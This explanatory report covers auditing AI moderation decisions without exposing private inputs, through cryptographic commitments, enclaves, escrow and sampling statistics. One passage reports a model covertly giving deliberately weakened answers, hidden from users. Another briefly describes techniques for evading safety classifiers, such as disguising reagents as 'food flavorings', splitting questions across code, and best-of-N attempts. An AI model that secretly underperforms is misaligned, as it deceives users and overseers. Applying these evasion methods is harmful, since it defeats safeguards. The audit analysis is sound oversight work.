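# Auditing whether moderation decisions were correct without exposing user inputs

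## What is being audited, and why are the inputs private?

Companies that run large AI models, called *providers* in this report, use automated systems to screen users' requests. For each request, the provider makes a *moderation decision* to allow it, deny it, or send it to a more restricted model. The decision can be a wrong denial, which blocks a request that the provider's policy permits, or a wrong allowance, which lets through a request that the policy forbids.

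An *auditor* is any party independent of the provider that judges whether the provider's decisions were right. Auditors would normally look for mistakes by reading requests and comparing each decision with the policy. This is hard with AI services because the requests contain medical questions, legal papers and unpublished accounts, and the people who sent them did not agree to have an outsider read them. Several technical and institutional methods are meant to let an auditor judge the decisions while reading few or none of the inputs.

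### The path of a request

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models open to the public in December 2026, is a good example because its maker, Anthropic, has documented its safeguards in some detail. Every request is first checked by *safety classifiers*, models that score a request or a response against a written policy and trigger the moderation decision. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected applications. A sentence in someone else's document can therefore trigger a block. For an auditor, the "input" is all of this material, and the user's typed message may be the smallest part of it.

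A request that passes the classifiers reaches the model, which may still decline because it was trained to refuse some requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, yet a developer's software receives both under the same label, "refusal". A second field gives the policy area of the classifier that fired, but it can be empty, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, so the response alone does not always show which component refused.

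The checks continue while the model writes. A block can come before the first word or partway through the answer, when the user has already read some of it.

What happens after a block depends on the subject. Anthropic redirects requests about offensive hacking techniques from Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Requests about much of biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, as do requests about a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. The Opus models run their own classifiers, which can block a rerouted request again. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch. Over the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, Anthropic reroutes a request only if the developer has turned rerouting on. Otherwise, the same classifier result leads to a denial. An auditor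 would need both the customer's settings and the classifier's score to know what the decision was.

One result can also affect many later messages. For about an hour after a reroute, the API can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model without trying Fable again. Those turns carry no refusal marker, because no model refused them, and a developer has to check the usage record to notice them. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss these turns.

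Some moderation decisions apply to accounts. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its strongest models for hacking-related work once suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. A business that has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users can lose access for the whole organisation. The right decision about a text can also depend on who sent it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter limits on cybersecurity help for accounts that the company assesses as higher-risk. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes that give organisations looser limits if they pass. An auditor who sees only the prompt and the policy may therefore be unable to tell whether the decision was right.

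### Who wants the decisions checked

Wrong denials harm users, who sometimes also have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in three categories (biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction), even when the model produced nothing. It picked these categories because it measures few false positives in them, but customers have no way to repeat that measurement.

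A sharper dispute arose in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that this was "not visible to the user". The practice became known through a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each release. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the limits visible. Because a weakened answer looks to the user like a normal response to an allowed request, user complaints could never have given a reliable count.

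Business customers worry about interruptions to their services. Governments are at least as concerned about harmful requests that are wrongly allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the regimes the company has to satisfy. When an Amazon report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The wider public also has a stake, because people can be harmed by a cyberattack that a model helped to plan. These victims were not party to the conversation and would not receive a refusal notice or a way to appeal.

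Many of the figures that providers publish don't measure whether moderation decisions were correct. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this doesn't show how often they were right to trigger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related reroutes in the company's own testing. Users had asked for fewer reroutes, but loosening any classifier would also reduce them. Anthropic also wrote that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but this statement doesn't give a rate of wrong allowances.

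The definition of a false positive also varies. The biology announcement describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic blocks out of caution, and it counts those blocks as false positives. The system card of September 2026 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which on a natural reading excludes the margin. Two people could therefore honestly report very different numbers of false positives from the same log.

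An audit also needs a source of right answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after responding. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the stronger classifier was also Anthropic's, and neither percentage would reflect harmful conversations that both systems missed. This concern is more than theoretical, because the method found large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed.

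The provider writes the policy, draws the sample, supplies the labels and defines the error, and no outsider can redo the calculation. This doesn't imply that the figures are dishonest.

### Why the inputs are private

Anthropic's biology classifier has blocked ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results, and the August 2026 update was meant to let more of them through. Some of the wrongly blocked messages in biology therefore come from people asking about their health, and these are the messages an auditor has the least right to read. Companies send material that is confidential for other reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on talks with more than 100 customers, many of which must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

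Contracts and statutes support these expectations. OpenAI offers business customers a data processing addendum, a contract that limits what it may do with personal data it handles on their behalf. It also offers a business associate agreement, which the American health privacy law HIPAA requires of firms that handle patient information for hospitals and insurers. Some customers also obtain zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. There is a legal exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

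In the simplest arrangement, the provider can see inputs that the auditor cannot. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of business customers' traffic and committed to logging all human access to the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which the provider's staff cannot read the inputs either. Customers keep the content on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only they control, and automated systems search it for patterns of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the text behind it unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to introduce in phases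 from autumn 2026, similarly lets customers store the records and sends flags to the customer's own reviewers.

These designs restrict which people can read the prompt, but software still has to process it, at least to answer it. The provider may therefore be unable to give the prompt to an auditor even if it wants to. Appeals reveal some content, but only from customers who think a decision went against them, so they don't reveal content that was wrongly allowed.

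Secrecy also protects the classifier. When OpenAI published the weights (the internal numerical settings) of some of its safety classifiers, Fortune (2025) quoted the AI safety professor David Krueger, who warned that openness "can help attackers as well as defenders". A provider may want to keep the classifier it uses from the public, and perhaps from the auditor too. The auditor would then have to establish how the classifier handled a prompt without seeing either one.

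### The technical terms and the four methods

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with that hash. For rerouted conversations, Anthropic's API stores a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that served it, but not the messages themselves. However, a hash does not hide a short or predictable message well, since anyone can hash guesses until one matches.

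A *commitment* is a short cryptographic value that makes later changes to data detectable without revealing the data. A common way to make one is to hash the data together with a long random secret, which prevents anyone from finding the data by hashing guesses. A provider could publish a commitment when it makes a decision and, months later, show an auditor the data and the secret to demonstrate that nobody had altered the record.

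An *encryption key* is the secret value that makes scrambled data readable again. Whoever holds the key controls who can read the data, so large customers ask to hold their own. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes this option. *Escrow* means holding encrypted records so that they can be opened only under agreed conditions. For instance, two organisations might each keep half of the key so that neither could read the records alone.

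A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, it might show that a particular classifier, run on the prompt behind a published commitment, gave a score above the blocking threshold. The auditor checks the proof without ever receiving the prompt.

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. It protects data during processing, whereas ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. In *attestation*, the hardware signs a report identifying the code an enclave is running, usually by a hash that a remote party can compare with the hash of code it trusts. This helps only if someone independent can inspect the code. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models from enclaves, notes that the assurances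 of Google's Private AI Compute are difficult to verify because the implementation is closed and Google offers no binary for inspection. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools give stronger and more checkable guarantees than policy alone, and lists appeals and software updates among the difficulties.

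Four audit methods use these tools to different degrees, and all must meet the same four requirements: a complete record, an authentic input, faithful execution and a correct outcome. With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider proves mathematically that the approved classifier produced a given decision on an input that stays hidden. With secure enclaves, checking software runs on the readable inputs inside isolated hardware and releases only its findings. With sampled disclosure from escrow, the provider or customer stores encrypted records, and reviewers open a small random sample under agreed conditions. With trusted-auditor access, a vetted outside organisation reads some of the real material, under confidentiality and limits on what it may publish.

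## What would show that a decision was right?

A moderation decision is right when it is the one the provider's written policy calls for. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on keeping safety classifiers accurate after release, expresses this as a measurable quantity, the probability that the system's final verdict agrees with the one the policy would give. It also notes that language-model safety has no agreed formal definition, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the installed classifier flags. By that standard every decision would be correct, so an auditor needs a separate judgement of each case to compare with the classifier's. The auditor also needs to know that the case under review is the one that occurred.

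Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests in a month, and its policy forbids 10,000 of them. The system denies 30,000 requests (counting reroutes as denials), and 9,000 of these denials are right.

| | Policy permits | Policy forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 9,969,000 | 1,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Denied | 21,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 9,990,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

The provider got 99.78% of its decisions right, but a system that allowed everything would get 99.9% right, because so few requests break the policy. Precision and recall are more useful measures. The classifier's *precision*, the share of its denials that were right, was 30% (9,000 of 30,000). Its *recall*, the share of forbidden requests that it denied, was 90% (9,000 of 10,000). In a real audit, nobody has this table. The provider knows how many requests it allowed and denied, and the auditor has to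 estimate the rest.

### The four requirements

A *complete record* is a log of every decision. Suppose the provider's log omits 15,000 of the 21,000 wrong denials because the software filed them as technical errors. The auditor then samples from the remaining 15,000 denials, of which 9,000 are right, and reports a precision of 60%. That is double the true figure, even if the auditor judged every sampled denial correctly. A log of refusals would have missed all the Fable 5 answers that Anthropic covertly weakened. The company later told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the now visible safeguards. A rise in recorded denials can therefore come partly from better recording.

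An *authentic input* is what the user actually sent, together with everything else the classifier read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's classifiers that any reviewer would misjudge without the context. Some attackers got the model to refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". Others scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. If the log kept only the final message, a reviewer would find it harmless, and so would fault the classifier for (correctly) blocking it and approve of a mistaken decision to allow it.

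*Faithful execution* means that the approved classifier and policy version produced the decision. A provider might show the auditor a thorough classifier but switch to a cheaper one at busy hours, in which case the auditor would have tested a system that some users never encountered. Providers also change versions for good reasons. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier came with rewritten rules, so the same question about a lab result could be blocked in July and answered in September. Without version numbers in the log, an auditor could not tell whether the rules had changed or the classifier was inconsistent.

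The remaining requirement is a *correct outcome*, meaning the decision is the one the policy calls for. A provider can meet the other three and fail this one. In the worked example, running a full log of genuine requests through the approved classifier would reproduce all 21,000 wrong denials and all 1,000 wrong allowances.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, drew this line between correct procedure and correct result for automated decisions in general. They call correct procedure *procedural regularity*, meaning that the decision-maker applies the same announced rules in every case. The decision-maker records the policy before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision can be reproduced from the policy and the inputs, and no interested party controls any random choice involved. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can demonstrate much of this while the policy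 and the inputs stay secret. But they write that procedural regularity does not "guarantee that such practices are themselves good policy".

Kroll and colleagues' case study was the lottery the US State Department uses to allot diversity visas. A lottery suits their method unusually well because any winner of a fair draw is a correct result, while a moderation decision can be wrong even if the procedure was followed perfectly. They also extend their tools to some properties of the policy itself, such as a guarantee that a lender's formula ignores race. A programmer can state that condition exactly, but nobody has an exact condition for "gives meaningful help to a cyberattacker". Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, doubted that technical tools were enough even for discrimination, since bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code.

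### Where the right answers come from

An auditor scores each decision against a *reference label*, a judgement that usually comes from trained reviewers who read the case alongside the policy, without seeing the classifier's decision. Two or more reviewers usually label each case separately, and someone else settles their disagreements. Providers also use models to produce reference labels. For its ChatGPT Images 2.0 tests, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader.

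*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) followed this practice. Two annotators chose between allow, warn, review and refuse for 27,819 cases. They agreed on 85.51%, which left about one case in seven without a settled label. The researchers sent those 4,032 cases to adjudication, along with 932 where the annotators agreed with each other but not with a model's independent assessment.

Raw agreement also flatters reviewers when harmful cases are rare, since two people who mark nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

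κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, where chance is the agreement they would reach by labelling at random, each at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 92.57% of cases but had a kappa of 0.664, which implies that chance alone would have given about 78% agreement. One reviewer marked 103 cases as harmful and the other marked 161, so an auditor who hired only the second would have reported 56% more harmful cases than one who hired only the first.

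The same study shows why reviewers must label what the moderation decision was about, whether that was the prompt alone or the prompt with its response. About 53% of its 6,000 prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs were harmful, because models usually answered the malicious prompts safely. Reviewers who see only the prompts will count many of these exchanges as wrongly allowed. They would be right if the policy forbids malicious requests, but not if it forbids only harmful responses.

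Agreement varies with the material too. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful various models' responses were. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters), was 0.799 overall, 0.818 for responses from GPT-4o and 0.534 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5. A provider therefore can't assume that an agreement figure measured on another company's model holds for its own.

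Denied requests are probably harder to label than average, because many of them lie near the policy's boundary. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives an idea of how much harder. It selected prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and agreement among its annotators reached a kappa of 0.55. The new labels also reversed the original safe/harmful label for 27.5% of the prompts, which came from the public dataset WildGuardMix. Training on the new labels gave slightly better classifiers, which is some evidence that the originals contained mistakes.

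*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) let five annotators answer "uncertain" and excluded those answers when calculating agreement with the reference label. An audit should account for uncertain answers because they can change its result. Suppose that reviewers of 900 denials find 225 clearly forbidden, 540 clearly permitted and 135 uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a precision of 29%. Counting them all as permitted gives 25% and counting them all as forbidden gives 40%, and the auditor should publish that range.

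### When the policy is vague or in dispute

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons reviewers disagree: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policy wording, and differences in values. Better training can reduce mistakes, and clearer drafting can help with ambiguity. Differences in values call for deliberation about whose view should count. A majority vote, the usual way to settle a label, doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

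Asking reviewers to explain their decisions is expensive, and their explanations may not match how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small, readable model to each reviewer's past labels. The model checks the text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and learns which combinations lead that reviewer to answer "unsafe". These models predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy. Applied to human labels, they also revealed systematic differences between demographic groups. An auditor could use the method to find policy clauses that reviewers interpret differently.

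Anthropic's published cybersecurity policy for Fable 5 shows how hard some of these clauses are to apply. It divides requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests while blocking "a large fraction". Either decision fits that statement, so a reviewer has no basis for labeling one right or wrong. High-risk dual use includes searching for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. A reviewer can't tell from the prompt whether other models could easily find a vulnerability, and the answer may change when a competitor releases a better model.

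Blocking probably harmless requests as a safety margin creates a similar problem. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. Suppose 12,000 of the 21,000 wrong denials in the worked example fall within such a margin. Precision is 30% if those 12,000 count as errors and 70% if they count as intended blocks. Reviewers could avoid this dispute by separately recording whether each request was harmful under the policy and whether the provider meant to block it.

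A decision can be correct under a clear policy that people reject. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, do work that falls in the high-risk class. Anthropic intends to block this work for Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to users it knows to be legitimate. Blocking a hired tester is therefore correct, though the tester may fairly think the policy is bad. An auditor who marked the block as a wrong denial would be applying their own policy instead of Anthropic's. The audit report should list the complaint under a separate heading, as an objection to the policy.

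### How many cases an auditor has to read

Precision is cheap to estimate. The auditor draws denials at random and counts how many were right. To come within a margin *d* of the true share *p* with 95% confidence, the sample needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases. With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.03 this gives 896, so about 900 readings put the estimate within three percentage points. The number hardly depends on the size of the service: 900 would do equally well for 3 million denials.

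Wrong allowances are far more expensive to find, because only about one allowed request in 10,000 is forbidden. The chance that a random sample of *n* allowed requests contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the *rule of three*:

n ≈ 3 / p

The auditor must read about 30,000 allowed requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong allowance. If the auditor reads *n* allowed requests and finds no wrong ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Reading only 900 and finding nothing wrong would therefore leave open the possibility of as many as 33,000 wrong allowances in the month, when the real number is 1,000. To estimate that number to within 50%, the auditor would need to find about 15 wrong allowances, which would take roughly 150,000 readings.

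All of this assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of harmless requests as forbidden, then among 30,000 allowed requests they will mark about 300 harmless ones along with the three that were wrongly allowed. Scaled up to the whole month, those 303 cases would suggest about 100,000 wrong allowances, about a hundred times the true number.

A reviewer error rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the paper's authors checked 76 responses that an automated judge had called safe. Individually, they marked one, none and three as unsafe, or between 0% and 4%. The judge may have been wrong in some of these cases, so the figures don't measure reviewer error alone. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, since by the rule of three even zero out of 76 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

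Epidemiologists face the same problem when they survey a rare disease with an imperfect test, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of forbidden cases that reviewers mark as forbidden, and *specificity* is the proportion of permitted cases that they mark as permitted. The correction works well for denials. If 30% of denials are right, reviewers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would find 27.7% of them right, and the formula would correct this to 30%.

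The formula barely helps for allowed requests, because its result depends on knowing the specificity (the share of harmless cases that reviewers label correctly) almost exactly. Suppose the auditor assumes that reviewers mislabel 1% of harmless cases. The formula gives about 12,000 wrong allowances if the real rate is 1.1%, and a negative number if it is 0.9%. Measuring a 1% error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 cases whose right label is already known, which is more than the audit sample contains.

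Having a second person reread every case that the first marked as forbidden takes less work. If the two make independent mistakes, the 300 false labels fall to about three. But their mistakes probably aren't independent, since a confusing request is likely to confuse both people.

A more promising approach is to read more of the requests that the classifier itself found suspicious. Many classifiers give a score as well as a verdict. The free moderation model covered by OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for instance, returns one for each category of harm. The auditor gives high-scoring requests a greater chance of selection and then weights each find by the inverse of that chance:

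estimated wrong allowances = sum of 1/πᵢ over the wrong allowances found

where πᵢ is the probability that case *i* entered the sample. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 wrong allowances are among the 1% of allowed requests with the highest scores. A sample of 3,000 from that 1% would contain about 24 of them, against about 30 false labels, which is a much better ratio than three to 300. Each find stands for about 33 requests, so the estimate for this group comes out close to 800.

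The method is less reliable for the other 99% of requests. A second sample of 3,000 from those requests would miss all 200 remaining wrong allowances 94% of the time, making the estimated total too low. When the sample did include one, that case would add about 3,300 to the estimate. The estimate would therefore be correct on average but usually wrong in any given month. Skipping the low-scoring requests entirely would bias the estimate, because weighting can't account for cases that had no chance of being selected. Those cases also matter most for security, since people disguise requests to get low scores.

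### The error rates that providers publish

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers' refusals than most providers, but even its figures are hard to interpret. It reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. That is about 19 more refusals in the random sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to show whether refusals rose slightly or not at all.

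Cunningham and colleagues reported that the successor system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. The paper defines the rate as the proportion of all queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop. The two descriptions agree only if practically every flagged query was harmless, and neither document mentions human review of the flagged queries. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% above, but the paper also lists a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older system, which would make the drop about a third.

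These documents also don't estimate how many harmful requests got through in live traffic. In the paper, paid testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that broad attacks are difficult, but it doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out attacks that obtained one or two answers and the testers' attempts don't resemble a sample of ordinary use.

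Averages can also hide where the errors fall. Safeguards that rarely interrupt users overall could still interrupt scientists constantly. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in outside testing, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the published pass rates imply that the safeguards diverted roughly one task in seven to a weaker model.

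OpenAI mostly reports results on test sets. Its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores between 79% and 83% for OpenAI's safety-reasoning models on two public moderation datasets. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. The provider in the worked example would score 45%. A provider with the precision and recall swapped would also score 45%, but it would deny only 30% of forbidden requests and almost never block a permitted one.

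OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor: a fast classifier picks out messages on biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model decides which to block. OpenAI tested the monitor on a deliberately difficult mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. It also ran a separate set of difficult tests on the model without such safeguards, and warns that the error rates from those tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

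The same document reports an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so the new model caught more harmful requests but also wrongly denied more benign ones. These figures can't be carried over to live traffic. Applied to the 10 million requests above, they would produce about 470,000 wrong denials, and fewer than 2% of all denials would be right. The real proportion is presumably much higher, because the benign questions in a biosecurity test are far more similar to harmful ones than most of what people ask a chatbot. *P2NIA* (Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for auditors who can only send test queries, whose estimates may be biased because they don't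 know the distribution of the platform's real data.

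## What record is left, and who can show it to an auditor?

An auditor can judge a past moderation decision only if the input still exists and someone is able and willing to show it to the auditor. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether a provider should keep its business customers' inputs. By December both offered arrangements in which the customer keeps the text and the provider keeps little more than an alert. An auditor would need those customers' cooperation as well as the provider's.

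### What zero data retention leaves behind

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. According to its developer documentation, these logs can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. If OpenAI approves a customer's application for zero data retention, it leaves that customer's content out of the logs. Since the exclusion covers content, OpenAI could still have a record that a classifier flagged a request, but not the request's text. An auditor could use such records to count moderation decisions but would need the text to check whether they were correct.

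Zero retention also has exceptions. Some features store data regardless of the customer's setting. A saved conversation, for example, stays until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can cache a prompt in encrypted, partly processed form for up to 24 hours to save computation. If the model uses another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives. This data would not help an auditor much, because it is scattered and does not show what the classifier decided.

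### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners, and stopped offering zero data retention for models of this class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, including those sent through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The rule affected organisations that had relied on zero retention, but not subscribers to Claude's consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

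Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are invisible in any single request. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic also pointed to thieves who use a company's stolen credentials. Their requests can look like ordinary work until software compares them with the company's usual traffic. OpenAI agreed about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

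If a provider blocks a request because of forty earlier ones, an auditor who reads only the blocked request will probably judge the block to be wrong. The auditor would also need authentic copies of the earlier requests, some of which may have come from other accounts.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. An auditor could use that log to check who read which conversations, but not whether the moderation decisions were correct.

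According to a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic considered the rule essential but expected it to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Many customers accepted the security argument but still found the models hard to use, because adding Anthropic to the companies that store their data meant notifying their own clients, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to having Anthropic review their data, not to review itself. Regulated firms already had cleared staff of their own, while Anthropic's reviewers were outsiders.

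The same article observed that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but had not shown why that should be 30 days. Thirty days is short for an audit, because an auditor who starts work at the end of a 90-day quarter would find the full text for only the last third of it. Some older conversations would survive because Anthropic had flagged them or had a legal duty to keep them, but these would not represent ordinary traffic well. The auditor would have to collect cases every month or arrange in advance for someone to set them aside.

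In September Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement for some customers. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the November release of Fable 5.2, still gives 30 days as the default minimum. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but only until Anthropic's new storage system reaches them. The Mythos models are excluded. Classifiers still screen zero-retention customers' requests in real time, so moderation decisions are made without the text behind them being kept.

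### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026 as a way to look for patterns across requests while offering zero retention. It has two main versions, which differ in where the records are stored.

In the first version, the customer stores them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises the steps in OpenAI's implementation guide:

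1. OpenAI's system selects an interaction, either because a safety classifier refers it or because a sampling policy picks it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's own storage, on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure.
3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not configure its storage to delete the record earlier.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy of the record.

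Automated systems examine related interactions together. When they identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff can decide from its category and severity alone whether to act against the account. If the customer has enabled its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record. If the customer later withdrew its key, presumably no one could read the record, including an auditor.

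Appeals also depend on the customer. OpenAI lets customers investigate an alert in their own systems before they decide what to share, so they could send only the parts of a conversation that help their case. OpenAI might see from its index that related records exist, but it would still have to ask the customer for them.

The second version, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, keeps the records on OpenAI's infrastructure. After written notice, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It then stores those customers' content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least some services, the logs contain only flagged content and a sample of requests.

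It is less clear who can decrypt these logs. In August, OpenAI described a planned option in which it would store the content but only the customer would control the keys. The developer documentation describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the keys. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI has some way to open the logs. If so, an auditor with legal authority might get the text from OpenAI without going through the customer.

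OpenAI has a stricter fallback, called Safety Retention, for when it needs to investigate a customer's use of a model for severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag as a possible violation. A record of this flagged content could reveal wrong flags, but it would leave out every harmful request that the classifiers missed.

The sampling policy affects which errors an auditor can find. Suppose the classifier in the worked example refers all 30,000 denials, and the policy samples one in 1,000 of the 9.97 million allowed requests. The stored records would include every wrong denial but only about one of the 1,000 wrong allowances. They would include more wrong allowances if the classifier also referred suspicious requests that it let through. To estimate an error rate for the whole service, the auditor would need to know how likely each kind of request was to be stored,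 which OpenAI decides.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version of customer storage on September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. It had consulted customers including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global financial system. Help Net Security noted that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their views may not represent the market.

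With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and outputs go to a cloud account that the customer controls, with its own keys and access rules. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage.

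Anthropic's system seems to leave a fuller record than OpenAI's, because it monitors a window of traffic and not only the interactions that a classifier or sampling policy selected. The record in the customer's account should therefore include ordinary allowed requests and any that the provider wrongly allowed. As of September, Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the window. A short window would limit how far back an auditor could look, and an attacker could exploit it by spacing out requests.

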